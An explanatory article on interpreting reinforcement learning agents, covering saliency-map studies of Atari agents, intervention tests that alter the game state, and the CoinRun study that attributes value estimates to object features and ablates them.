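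## Heat maps of Atari agents and what happened when the game was changed

To test a claim about a classifier, researchers have to find new photographs or edit old ones. With a game-playing agent, they can also change the game, for example by moving an enemy or resetting the score, and see what the agent does next. For several years hardly anyone did this. Researchers instead drew heat maps of agents playing Atari video games, watched them play, and inferred their strategies from both. In 2019, a group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst changed the games and found that several plausible inferences failed.

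### Blurring one spot at a time

Early heat maps of agents used the gradient and were hard to read. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) adapted the grey-square test. They blurred part of the image instead of covering it, because a square adds its own colours and edges.

Let I be the current frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is largest at a chosen point and fades away over several pixels. The altered frame is, pixel by pixel:

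I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

A white pixel of the ball might have the value 1 in the frame and 0.2 in the blurred copy. Where the mask is 0.5, the altered pixel is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. This blurs the ball, which makes its position less certain.

The network then processes both frames, and the changes in its outputs give the chosen point one score for the policy and one for the value:

policy score = ½ × Σ (logit − logit′)², summed over all actions

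value score = ½ × (V − V′)²

Suppose the logits for "up", "stay" and "down" are 2, 1 and 0, and become 1, 1 and 0.5 when the ball is blurred. The policy score is ½ × (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625. If the value estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the value score is ½ × 0.04 = 0.02. Greydanus and colleagues computed both scores at every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80 × 80 frame needed 256 blurred copies. They drew the policy map in blue and the value map in red.

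The policy score can be high even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. If a blur lowers all three logits by 1, the score is 1.5, but the softmax leaves each action's probability unchanged. Greydanus and colleagues used logits rather than probabilities because they produced sharper maps.

### Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout

Their Pong agent, which plays a simple form of table tennis, beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the maps highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the ball and this opponent are completely predictable.

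The maps support this only weakly, because the agents have a memory, a layer that carries numbers over from one frame to the next. The method blurs only the latest frame, so an agent that had been following the ball could manage without seeing it for a moment. Playing the agent against a different opponent would be a more direct test. Greydanus and colleagues examined the memory separately by shrinking its numbers by 1%. This had the largest effect just before the ball reached the paddle, but they point out that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

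In Space Invaders, where a ship shoots at rows of aliens, the policy map highlighted one alien before the agent fired, and the value map highlighted it afterwards, as the reward approached. The researchers inferred that the agent aims at individual aliens rather than firing indiscriminately.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good players dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball gets above the wall and destroys many bricks from there. In the heat maps, the far left of the wall suddenly became prominent and stayed so for about 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues had expected the maps to mark possible tunnel sites from early in the game. They described the change as a "tunneling mode" that the agent enters within a single frame.

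That mark was in the value map, so it shows that the value estimate depended on that part of the wall, not that the agent was aiming there.

The maps were also useful for studying agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, partly trained agents seemed to follow the corridors they had cleared of dots, and the maps did not highlight the ghosts. This prompted the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero instead of a penalty, which anyone could verify.

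### Agents with planted hints

Greydanus and colleagues also built agents for which they knew what a heat map should highlight. They encoded a strong expert agent's most likely action in "hint pixels" at the top of each frame, then trained new agents to imitate the expert. An agent could do this by copying the hints and ignoring the game. Control agents saw random hints, so they had to learn from the game.

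Both kinds of agent scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. Their heat maps differed clearly in all three games.

Thirty-one students at Oregon State University then watched videos of two Breakout agents, one that had trained with real hints and one control agent. They judged which had the more robust strategy, first without heat maps and then with them:

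| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent trained on hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 18 of the 31 students chose the correct agent, up from 11 without them. The other 13 chose the wrong agent or could not decide. All the students saw the plain videos first, so a second look at the agents may explain some of the improvement. Their other answers suggest that the maps did help. Without maps, 67.7% said that the agent trained on hints relied on the ball. With maps, the same percentage said it relied mainly on the hint pixels.

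### Scoring the action instead of the whole output

Other researchers altered the frame differently or used different scores. Iyer and colleagues (2018) located whole objects in the frame, painted them over and measured how far the *Q-value* of the chosen action fell. An action's Q-value is the return the agent expects if it takes that action now and then continues as usual.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, objected that a piece of the picture can change this number without having anything to do with the choice. Remove the queen from a chess position and every move becomes worse, including moves the queen has no part in. Their method, SARFA, first turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, and takes Δp, the drop in the chosen action's probability. It then computes D, a measure of how much the probabilities of the other actions have changed relative to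 one another (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The final score combines them:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

score = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

If three moves have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, the agent chooses the one with 2. The table compares the scores for three different effects of removing a piece. The half squared change applies the formula of Greydanus and colleagues to Q-values.

| Q-values without the piece | What the piece does | Half squared change | Drop in chosen Q-value | SARFA |
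|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | Helps every move equally | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | Helps only the chosen move | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2, 1, 2 | Holds back a different move | 2 | 0 | 0.36 |

Only the piece in the middle row specifically supports the chosen move, and the half squared change ranks it last. SARFA correctly gives zero to the piece that helps every move. But it barely lowers the score of the piece that holds back a different move, although Puri and colleagues designed K to give such pieces low scores.

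Forty chess players tested the maps by solving puzzles with a map of the move that Stockfish, a strong chess program, would play. They solved 56.67% of the puzzles without a map and 72.41% with a SARFA map. They did worse with the other two kinds of map than with none, solving 40.84% with the method of Greydanus and colleagues and 24.60% with that of Iyer and colleagues. However, the study measured whether a map points people to the best move, and the pieces that make a move good may not be the ones that most affected the program's calculation.

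In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods without relying on human judgement. They trained agents on four games and repeated the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on classifiers. The blur maps changed little when the output layer's weights were randomised, although the choice of action depends on that layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference. Scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the learned weights, so the fault was in the formula that counts all the actions.

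Huber and colleagues also ran the insertion test, which restores the pixels of an obscured frame, starting with the highest-ranked. No method did best in every version of this test. SARFA worked best for the advantage of the chosen action over the others. Covering patches with a plain colour worked best for the value of the state, if the colour suited the way the researchers had obscured the frame. Most of the maps regularly marked the displayed score, which is a good clue to the value of a state, but Huber and colleagues saw no SARFA map that did.

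### Attention as part of the agent

Another approach is to build the agent so that a map is part of its computation. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, divided the convolutional network's output into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell has one list of numbers to match against, called a *key*, and another to pass on. At every step, the agent's memory produces four *queries*. The network multiplies each query by every key, turns that query's results into weights with a softmax over the cells, and takes the weighted sum of the lists the cells pass on.

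If three cells match a query with strengths of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The part of the network that chooses the action receives only the weighted sum, so a cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. The agents' median score over the Atari games was 407% of human level, compared with 284% for a conventional network.

To test the attention weights, Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero, and the agent's scores in four games stayed broadly the same. They also pasted an extra fish into the frames of Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine and shoots at enemies. The fish came from the left at the start of the game, which never happens in training. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent approached it, fired and turned away. Because the fish existed only in the picture, the shot could not destroy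 it, so the agent turned back and fired again.

The fish experiment is good evidence because it measures what the agent did, not only where the map was bright. It supports the modest claim that the agent responds to enemies it sees in unfamiliar places. Mott and colleagues also described bright spots beside the ship in Space Invaders as "trip-wires" that make the agent dodge when a bullet crosses them. That claim is more elaborate, and they did not test it in this way. Such interpretations are harder to make because each grid cell combines information from a patch of the frame and, since the convolutional part has its own memory, from neighbouring cells in earlier frames. A bright cell over a ghost may therefore carry more information than the ghost's present position.

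*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) adds a simpler attention module to a standard network. One version played about as well as the standard network but gave coarse maps. Another gave sharp maps but generally played worse, averaging 1,549 points in Space Invaders against the standard network's 3,867. The paper also compares the maps with recordings of where human players looked. The models mostly matched human gaze better than chance, and none was clearly best. But agreement with people is a doubtful standard for an explanation, because an agent may play well by using something people ignore.

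They also interpreted tunnelling in Breakout differently, although the behaviour was the same and the maps were similar. In the coarser maps, attention stayed on the upper part of the screen after the ball had broken through. They speculated that this agent had no concept of a tunnel and simply hit the ball wherever it had already managed to hit bricks.

### Forty-six claims

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used heat maps to support claims about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 such claims. All of them treated the marked areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of the behaviour. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

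Two of the three claims came from researchers who had altered the picture. Their Ms. Pac-Man agent seemed to have memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet next to a path it had taken in training, and the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders they inverted a triangular formation of ships, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and did not clear them. To test the third claim, that a Seaquest agent had not learned the importance of surfacing for oxygen, researchers ran more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

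Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One paper explained that an agent shot at a diver because it had "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could prove that explanation wrong. They recommend stating every claim in three parts: which things the map marks, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour results. The claim about tunnelling then becomes "the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, so it moves the paddle to hit the ball there".

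The game program draws each frame from a hidden state, which records details such as where the ball is and which bricks remain. Blurring a frame changes its pixels but not this state, and no state of Breakout produces a blurred ball. A network that has never seen such a frame may respond to it in ways unrelated to how it plays. People describe the agent in terms of the state, with words like "ball", "tunnel" and "enemy", so a test of such a description should change the state and have the program draw the new frame.

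Atrey and colleagues did this with Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that let researchers set the game state directly. The changes have to be chosen carefully so that their effects can be interpreted. Mirroring the wall in Breakout preserves the tunnel, but moving the player to a new position may alter several relevant things at once. The team trained a standard actor-critic agent on each of two games and made gradient, blur and object-masking maps of the same altered states.

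In a survey whose literature search ended in 2024, Saulières found that heat maps still dominate the methods that explain a single action by showing which parts of the input mattered. Across all types of explanation for reinforcement learning agents, only 55 of 238 papers compared their explanations with those of another method, and the same number included a user study.

### Moving the tunnel

In Breakout, the trained agent's heat map was bright around a gap in the bricks. If this was because the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright area should move with the gap. To test this, Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole brick pattern sideways, mirrored it, and mirrored it together with the ball and paddle.

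The bright area did not follow the tunnel when the bricks moved. Shifting them to the left made the tunnel less prominent on the heat map, and shifting them to the right made it more prominent. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen, and came neither from the tunnel alone nor from its position relative to the ball and paddle.

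This is less surprising because the network's dense layer has separate weights for every position. If an agent nearly always digs in one place, training does little to make the network respond the same way to a gap elsewhere. "Aims at tunnels" would then be too broad a description of an agent that had learned what to do when certain bricks are missing from one part of the wall.

This result weakens the tunnelling explanation because it casts doubt on inferring what the agent has learned from the saliency map. The original map looked like strong evidence for a general concept, but it changed when the frame was altered in a way that should have left that concept intact. The agent does visibly dig tunnels, but Atrey and colleagues did not measure whether it steered the ball towards the moved gap, so that part of the claim remains untested. Their agent also had no memory, unlike the one Greydanus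 and colleagues had studied, and might have learned something different. Still, anyone who infers from a bright patch on a single frame that the agent aims at tunnels now has to show that the patch moves with the tunnel.

### The score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover every passage on a board while avoiding enemies. To the researchers' surprise, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. They proposed that the agent used the score to track where it was on its usual route, which could work because the game is deterministic. To test this, they changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded the reward and the saliency of the score over the first 1,000 time steps.

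All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, and some did much more damage than others. The saliency of the score stayed close to its original course throughout. The table shows the correlation, over time, between the change in reward and the change in saliency:

| Displayed score | Object masking | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
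| Changed to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Held at one number | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 |

The correlations for gradient maps reached 0.286. Three of the four object-masking correlations are statistically significant, but successive time steps in a game are not independent, so these results are less certain than they look. More importantly, the correlations are small, and even one of 0.286 would account for only about 8% of the variation.

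Atrey and colleagues conclude that the agent's behaviour cannot be inferred from the saliency map, since much the same saliency appeared in good and bad play. They are right, but the map did correctly mark the score as relevant, since changing the score changed how well the agent played. The map could not show how the agent used the score, or therefore which changes would do the most harm.

The other Amidar experiment concerned enemies. Those near the player seemed to be more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies and avoid them. If so, saliency should fall as distance grows, giving a negative correlation. Atrey and colleagues first measured this in 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved the enemies closer or farther away and measured it again:

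| Enemy | Object masking, ordinary play | Object masking, enemy moved | Blur, ordinary play | Blur, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, because the p-value given with it is 0.35.)

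With object masking, only enemy 4 clearly showed the pattern that the researchers thought they had seen, even in ordinary play. Heat-map videos can mislead viewers, who notice the moments that fit their expectations. The blur maps are more interesting than Atrey and colleagues suggest by reporting no correlation. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were near. When the researchers moved the enemies, this relationship disappeared for four of them and weakened for enemy 1. The original correlation may have come from something else that varies with distance during play, such as the part of the board the player has reached. The samples of moved enemies were smaller for enemies 2 to 5, so the researchers could have missed a weak effect of distance.

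Huber and colleagues object that the experiments by Atrey and colleagues still relied on manual inspection of the maps, both to form the hypotheses and to check them. Atrey and colleagues say that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with a memory, because the agent carries the effects of one change into the next. They recommend using heat maps to explore an agent and finding explanations by other means.

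### Why the hint pixels still count

This criticism applies less to the hint-pixel result than to the tunnelling explanation. Greydanus and colleagues had set up the agent's training so that copying hints was the easy way to succeed, so they did not have to infer the copying from the maps. The maps highlighted the hints for agents trained this way but not for the control agents, so the comparison tested for both misses and false alarms.

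The hints are also an unusually simple target. They don't represent an object in the game that could be somewhere else or moving at a different speed, so the difference between changing the pixels and changing the game's state hardly matters. They stay in a fixed place, so the heat map only has to show whether the agent's outputs depend on that place. This can be valuable to know, for instance if a warehouse robot depends on a timestamp in the corner of its camera image. But the result doesn't support using the same kind of map to infer a strategy such as luring, aiming or tunnelling.

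Scrambling the hints during play would give even stronger evidence, because an agent that copies them should fail immediately, while a control agent should be unaffected.

### Heat maps as measurements over training

Recent work has mostly tried to improve the maps or turn them into numbers. *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, a 2025 conference paper by Zuo, Khan and colleagues, describes VisionMask, a separate network trained to draw a map for each possible action. It learns to mark pixels that lead the agent to the same action when the rest of the frame is replaced by background, while the unmarked pixels alone should leave the agent undecided. On the paper's accuracy measure, VisionMask scored 95.9% in Super Mario Bros, compared with 16.9% for both the blur maps and SARFA. In a driving simulation, VisionMask scored 98.1% and SARFA 97.6%. These tests favour VisionMask because they resemble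 its training task. They also hide pixels, as the older methods do, so they don't address the objection that the game itself stays the same.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to meeting it. They add up the relevance of all the pixels in an object, such as the ball, the paddle or the bricks, and average the totals over a fixed set of 50 frames instead of interpreting single maps. Repeating this throughout training gives a curve for each object. Because the frames never change, any change in a curve must come from the network's weights, not from edges in the picture. They mostly use layer-wise relevance propagation, the attribution method that VITAL also used, and repeat the main results with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring.

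Agents were trained with four learning algorithms on four Atari games. In Breakout, relevance in the heat maps at first changed similarly under all four algorithms, shifting from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle before the agents' play noticeably improved. The bricks ended up with about 60% of the relevance in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, two algorithms that learn Q-values, but only about 20% in agents trained with the actor-critic algorithms A2C and PPO.

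This suggests a prediction, that a change to the bricks should hurt the DQN and QR-DQN agents more. Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

Δr = (reward after the change − reward before) / reward before

An agent that falls from 400 points to 20 has a Δr of −0.95. For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr approached −1, which means almost complete failure, while A2C and PPO agents stayed close to 0. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of them. The maps had pointed to a weakness that the ordinary scores did not show, and changing the game confirmed it in the agents' play. Of the 46 earlier claims, 43 lacked this kind of evidence.

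The two pairs of algorithms differ in many ways besides the relevance of the bricks, though, so DQN and QR-DQN might be fragile to new colours for another reason. One could separate these possibilities by comparing agents trained with the same algorithm, to see whether those with more relevance on the bricks are more fragile.

A second experiment used a version of Pong with two balls. In one variant only the first ball earned rewards, and in another both did. The researchers then set up 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. Agents mostly went for the ball with more relevance in their heat maps, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference. The researchers had changed the game and measured a choice, as Atrey and colleagues had asked. Agents sometimes went for the second ball even when it earned them nothing, which fits the relevance it kept in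 their maps.

The third experiment is less convincing. A simulated arm had to press the button that matched a colour on a screen, and its policy relied more on sensing its joints than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were. They trained new agents with moving buttons, and the buttons had more relevance in these agents. But the new agents hardly learned the task, scoring an average of −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the originals. Testing the original agents with moved buttons would have checked the suspicion directly.

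These experiments answer the objection for claims about how much an agent depends on an object's appearance or which of two objects it prefers, but not for claims about what the agent has learned about the game. The curves cover only objects that a person has listed in advance, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide relations such as distance and speed. An Amidar agent that avoids nearby enemies must use its distance from them, and the total relevance of the enemy's pixels would not show whether the agent had learned to do so.

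## The CoinRun agent: object features, value estimates and edited weights

An Atari game looks much the same every time, so an agent can do well with responses tied to fixed places on the screen. An agent cannot rely on this in CoinRun, which generates a new level for every attempt. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, studied a CoinRun agent. They divided its value estimate among objects such as coins and buzzsaws, then edited the network's weights to check whether the agent needed the features they had labelled.

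### The game and the network

CoinRun is a platform game seen from the side. The agent runs and jumps towards a coin at the end of the level, avoiding buzzsaws, moving enemies and chasms with lava at the bottom. The network receives one colour frame, 64 pixels square, with the agent always in the centre. The game paints two small squares in the top left corner, and their shades show the agent's horizontal and vertical velocity. For example, a white left-hand square means the agent is moving right at full speed. The agent has nine actions, three of which do nothing.

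The only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting the coin, and the discount factor is 0.999 per time step. If the bonus counts as 1, the value function estimates the probability of reaching the coin, reduced a little for every step it will take. A coin that the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps has a value of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. An estimate of 0.90 can therefore mean either that the coin is some way off or that there is something dangerous between the agent and the coin.

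Hilton and colleagues trained the agent for about 2 billion time steps with PPO, an actor-critic algorithm. The trained agent failed only about one level in 200.

The network has five convolutional layers, 1a, 2a, 2b, 3a and 4a. The first has 16 channels and the others have 32. Pooling follows every layer except 2a. Next come two dense layers, then ten outputs, one for the value and nine for the action logits. The policy and the value function share all the layers before those outputs.

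The researchers designed this network partly to be easy to interpret. They started from an existing design with 12 convolutional layers and cut these to five. This change helped most, because it concentrated the object detectors in layer 2b instead of spreading them over several layers. They also gave the agent no memory, so that they would never have to visualise several frames at once. A larger agent with a memory could be much harder to understand.

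Each activation in layer 2b depends on a 24-by-24-pixel patch of the frame, which is large enough to hold an object and some of its surroundings. Hilton and colleagues found the other layers much harder to interpret. Features in the earlier layers seemed to be mostly memorised arrangements of colours, and features in the later layers mixed combinations of objects in ways the team could not decipher.

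### Dividing the value estimate among objects

Let A be the part of the network that turns a frame *x* into the activations of layer 2b, and F the part that turns those activations into the value estimate, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). Hilton and colleagues applied integrated gradients to F instead of the whole network, with a layer of zeros as the baseline and ten points along the path. The attributions therefore add up to V(x) − F(0), and F(0) was about the same size as the agent's average value estimate. Hilton and colleagues describe positive attributions as good news for the agent and negative ones as bad news.

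Suppose one channel has an activation of 2 over a coin, another has an activation of 1 over a buzzsaw, and the value is 0.8 + 0.05 × coin − 0.1 × buzzsaw. The attributions are 0.1 and −0.1, so the value is 0.8, the same as with neither object there. Attributing the value to a hidden layer shows that both objects mattered and their effects cancelled out, which can't be seen from the value alone. Because each attribution belongs to a channel as well as a position, it also gives some indication of what kind of object was responsible.

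With 32 channels at every position, there are too many attributions to display. The researchers reduced them with *non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF), which approximates a table of numbers M as the product of two smaller tables, W and H, that contain no negative numbers. Here is a case with three positions (the rows of M) and three channels (its columns):

```
    M            W          H
4  2  0        2  0      2  1  0
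2  1  0   =    1  0  ×   0  0  1
0  0  3        0  3
```

The rows of H are the features. The first combines channels 1 and 2, which always occur together in this table, and the second is channel 3 alone. W holds the amount of each feature at each position. Because no entry in W or H is negative, one feature can't cancel another, so the features tend to correspond to separate parts of the scene.

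The real table had 32 columns and a row for each position in a few thousand frames of play. Attributions can be negative, so Hilton and colleagues put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. For example, (3, −2, 0) became (3, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). They also tried NMF on the activations, but when they wanted only a few features, attributions gave more relevant ones, because a channel can be very active without affecting the value. Most features were close to a single channel, so they were nearly individual units.

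To label a feature, the researchers looked at the patches of frames where it was most active. The labels included "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "left end of platform". The researchers gave each feature a colour and drew circles of that colour on the frame where the feature had a large attribution, sizing each circle by the attribution. A viewer can step through a whole attempt at a level and see which objects raise or lower the value estimate.

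Like all labels based on the strongest examples, these can miss other things that activate a feature. Hilton later pointed out that one feature is often active on platforms without buzzsaws, although all its dataset examples contain a buzzsaw. When the researchers looked for the strongest example at each position separately, they found that the coin feature also responds to the velocity square in the top left corner when the square is white. Responding to two unrelated things would make the feature polysemantic, but the dense layers have separate weights for each position, so they can treat activity in that corner as speed and activity elsewhere as a coin.

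### Failures and hallucinations

The researchers used this display to study levels that the agent had failed, and found that they could usually work out why. They describe three cases, which they selected by hand:

- A moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far right, and when the buzzsaw reappeared it was too late to avoid it.
- The agent pressed "down", which can cancel a jump, while it was standing on a box. It stepped off the box and onto an enemy.
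- The agent jumped towards a platform that then moved below the edge of the frame, and did not go far enough to the right to land on it.

In the first and third cases, the agent would have needed a memory to account for something it could no longer see. Chance also often contributed to failures, because the agent picks its actions at random. These explanations are more modest than the claims about luring and tunnelling in Atari games, and anyone with the game could test them. For the first case, one could make the enemy transparent and see whether the agent still drifts into the buzzsaw.

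Hilton and colleagues also searched for mistakes in the value function. They used generalised advantage estimation, a calculation from the agent's training that compares what happened with what the value function had predicted. For each time step, it starts with the surprise:

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

It then adds the surprises of later steps, multiplying each by 0.999 × 0.95 once for every step of delay. If the value rises from 95% to 98% for one frame and then returns to 95%, with no reward, the surprise at the 98% frame is 0.999 × 0.95 − 0.98, or about −0.03. A large positive or negative total marks a frame where either something unexpected happened or the estimate was wrong.

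The search found two frames with what the article calls hallucinations, in which a feature responded to an object that was not there. In one, the value rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. In the other, the value fell from 94% to 85% when the agent, which was grey-blue in that level and crouching in front of a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but the attribution assigned most of the effect to the agent's body.

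The evidence is better for the coin than for the buzzsaw. In the buzzsaw frame, most of the features had both large positive and large negative attributions, and a substantial part of the total attribution belonged to none of them. Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for this. One could test whether the resemblance caused the fall in value by painting over the crouching agent's surroundings, or recolouring the agent, and then recomputing the value.

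Both errors lasted a single frame and did not affect what the agent did, so someone watching it play would not notice these faults in the value function.

### When good news has a minus sign

Coins usually had positive attributions and enemies negative ones, as expected, but there were exceptions. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it.

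Hilton and colleagues' best guess is that this happens when things nearly always occur together. Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could learn either of these rules:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the coin | +1 | +3 |
| Effect of the wall | +1 | −1 |
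| Both in view | +2 | +2 |
| Coin without the wall | +1 | +3 |
| Wall without the coin | +1 | −1 |

Training does not distinguish between the two networks, because they give the same estimate whenever the coin and the wall appear together. The second network's negative attribution to the wall is correct, but a viewer who concludes that walls are bad for the agent will be wrong about every level it has ever played. The sign of the attribution matters only in a level where one object appears without the other, because the networks would then give different estimates.

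An attribution can therefore be faithful to the network and still give a misleading idea of what the network learned about the game. To find out which reading is right, researchers have to build a level that has one object without the other.

### Removing a feature from the weights

To test the labels, Hilton and colleagues tried to make the agent blind to one kind of hazard. Let **v** be the list of 32 numbers that defines the buzzsaw feature, with one number per channel. The following matrix removes the part of any activation that lies along **v**:

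P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of v's entries. With only two channels and v = (2, 1), the activation (3, 1) has a component along v of (3 × 2 + 1 × 1) / 5 = 1.4. Subtracting 1.4 × (2, 1) leaves (0.2, −0.4), which contains none of the feature.

The researchers built this step into the network permanently by multiplying the weights of the next convolutional layer by P. Since the feature was close to a single channel, the edit was nearly the same as deleting that channel's weights, which amounts to an ablation. They made a second agent with the same edit for enemies that move left, then tested each agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by the object the agent hit:

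| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left other failures about as rare as before. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies had a less specific effect, as collisions with right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can turn round, so an agent that fails to react to one moving left may hit it after it turns. The feature may also help detect enemies in general.

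The researchers had labelled both features before removing them, and each label correctly predicted which object the agent would run into. Bau and colleagues had looked up the labels of their ski-resort units only after removing them. The collisions also show that the policy used the CoinRun features. Hilton and colleagues had found these features by attributing the value estimate, which has no influence on the trained agent's actions, but the policy depends on the same layer.

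When the game did not draw the buzzsaws, the original agent hit one in 32.20% of levels (last row of the table). This was an increase of 31.8 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for the edit, so removing the feature had only about 39% of the effect of making the buzzsaws invisible. Editing further features in the same way raised this to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the coloured circles did not reveal.

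This limits what one can safely conclude from the display. For example, the agent may still avoid a buzzsaw even if the buzzsaw feature is inactive near it.

### Clouds of colour

Hilton and colleagues relied on dataset examples because optimising images by gradient ascent did not work. It produced simple patterns for the first layer but only featureless clouds of colour for deeper layers, although the same method gave recognisable images for InceptionV1.

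They tried most of the remedies developed for classifiers. They shifted the image by more or fewer pixels between steps, penalised extreme colours, and optimised for NMF features instead of single channels. They also tried to match the activations of a reference frame. They suspected that the game's graphics were too uniform, so they retrained the agent with randomly generated pictures for the objects, with noise added to the frames and, briefly, with adversarial examples. None of this noticeably improved the images.

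Their explanation is that CoinRun requires very little vision. The game draws only a few kinds of object, so a network can tell them apart by small arrangements of pixels. Suppose that coins are the only objects with a certain shade of yellow. A unit that responds to yellow will detect coins perfectly during play without responding to their shape. The image that activates this unit most is a patch of the strongest possible yellow, which looks nothing like a coin, but its dataset examples would all show coins.

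Both kinds of picture are correct here. The optimised image shows what the unit computes, and the examples show what that computation detects in the game. The examples would be the better guide to what the agent will do in an ordinary level, but the optimised image would be the better guide if somebody added a yellow enemy.

Earlier results on Atari agents had been mixed. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) provided agents trained with seven algorithms on 55 games, and software for generating images from them. In Seaquest, the submarine and the seabed seemed to appear in an image for one output of an agent trained with Rainbow, a more elaborate version of DQN. Images for the outputs of an ordinary DQN agent showed nothing recognisable. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, one of three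 units from a Rainbow agent's dense layer seemed to respond to the lanes.

Such and colleagues adjusted the penalties by hand to improve the pictures for the third convolutional layer, and even then they could not always tell what a picture meant. One unit's image was unclear until they looked at the real patches that activated it most, which showed the submarine close to the surface. They had also noticed that a unit in an agent trained with a third algorithm, Ape-X, seemed to follow the submarine. They confirmed this by finding the patches that activated the unit most, without needing an optimised image.

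Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, met the same difficulty with another kind of network trained on CoinRun, which predicts the reward from two successive frames. The reward is 10 if the agent has just reached the coin and 0 otherwise, and the networks predicted it well on ordinary play. Filan then optimised pairs of frames to maximise the predicted reward, using wave patterns and random shifts as in the work on classifiers. The resulting images looked like coloured noise, with pink areas in the first frame turning cyan in the second, and their predicted rewards ranged from about 200 to 1,200.

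The pictures did not show a recognisable coin, but they led Filan to try random noise. When both frames were the same noise image, one network's predicted reward averaged about 70, seven times the highest reward in the game. This is a real fault in the network that no frames from the game could have revealed.

### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found features for objects in layer 2b, and CoinRun arranges these objects differently in each level. The objects' colours and shapes and the rules of the game hardly vary, and the layers that seemed to deal with them were hard to interpret. This suggested the *diversity hypothesis*, that a network tends to develop features people can understand, at some level of abstraction, if and only if its training is varied enough at that level.

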